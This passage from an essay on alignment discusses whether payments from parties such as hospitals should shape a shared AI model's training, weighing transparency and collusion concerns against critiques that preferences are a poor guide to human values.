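All these policies protect a user who assumes that an answer serves the user's own interests. Hospitals that pay to shape a shared model could breach the same trust if their patients didn't know. An ad carries a label, but a payment that shaped training affects every answer a little, so no single sentence can be marked as sponsored. The provider would have to publish who the parties were, what they asked for and what they paid. Parties might object, since secret reports are one of the provider's few defenses against collusion.

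### Whether preferences should settle it

Both objections so far concern whose preferences the model should follow. Some writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, question whether preferences are the right guide. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes among people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. People can prefer things that harm them or others, often because they are misinformed. He argues for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. A payment rule that adds up reward models doesn't distinguish harmful preferences from reasonable ones.

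*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that preferences are a poor summary of human values, and that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. For a medical summarizer, one of these standards would be accuracy, and it would not depend on how much a hospital would pay for fewer invented test results.

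In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues still rely on preferences but look to the theory of voting and collective decisions for guidance. They ask who should give feedback and in what form, as well as how to combine it. Payments address only how to combine feedback and leave the other two questions to whoever draws up the list of parties.

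A supporter of payments can accept much of this. Standards can rule out some models before the parties report, and a payment rule can then be used to choose among the rest. If two honest hospitals still disagree about whether summaries should be technical or plain, no principle of fairness determines which style is better, but someone has to decide between them even if no money is charged. Any method that gives more weight to stronger preferences also needs some way to discourage exaggeration.

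The critics' best reply is that whoever draws up the standards would then make the important decisions. It would be easy to move an issue from one stage to the other, for instance by calling the amount of detail about a drug's side effects a matter of style. A wealthy hospital would want it treated as style, because the hospital could then pay for its preference. The patients would want it treated as a standard, and they need a say in which it is before any party submits a report.
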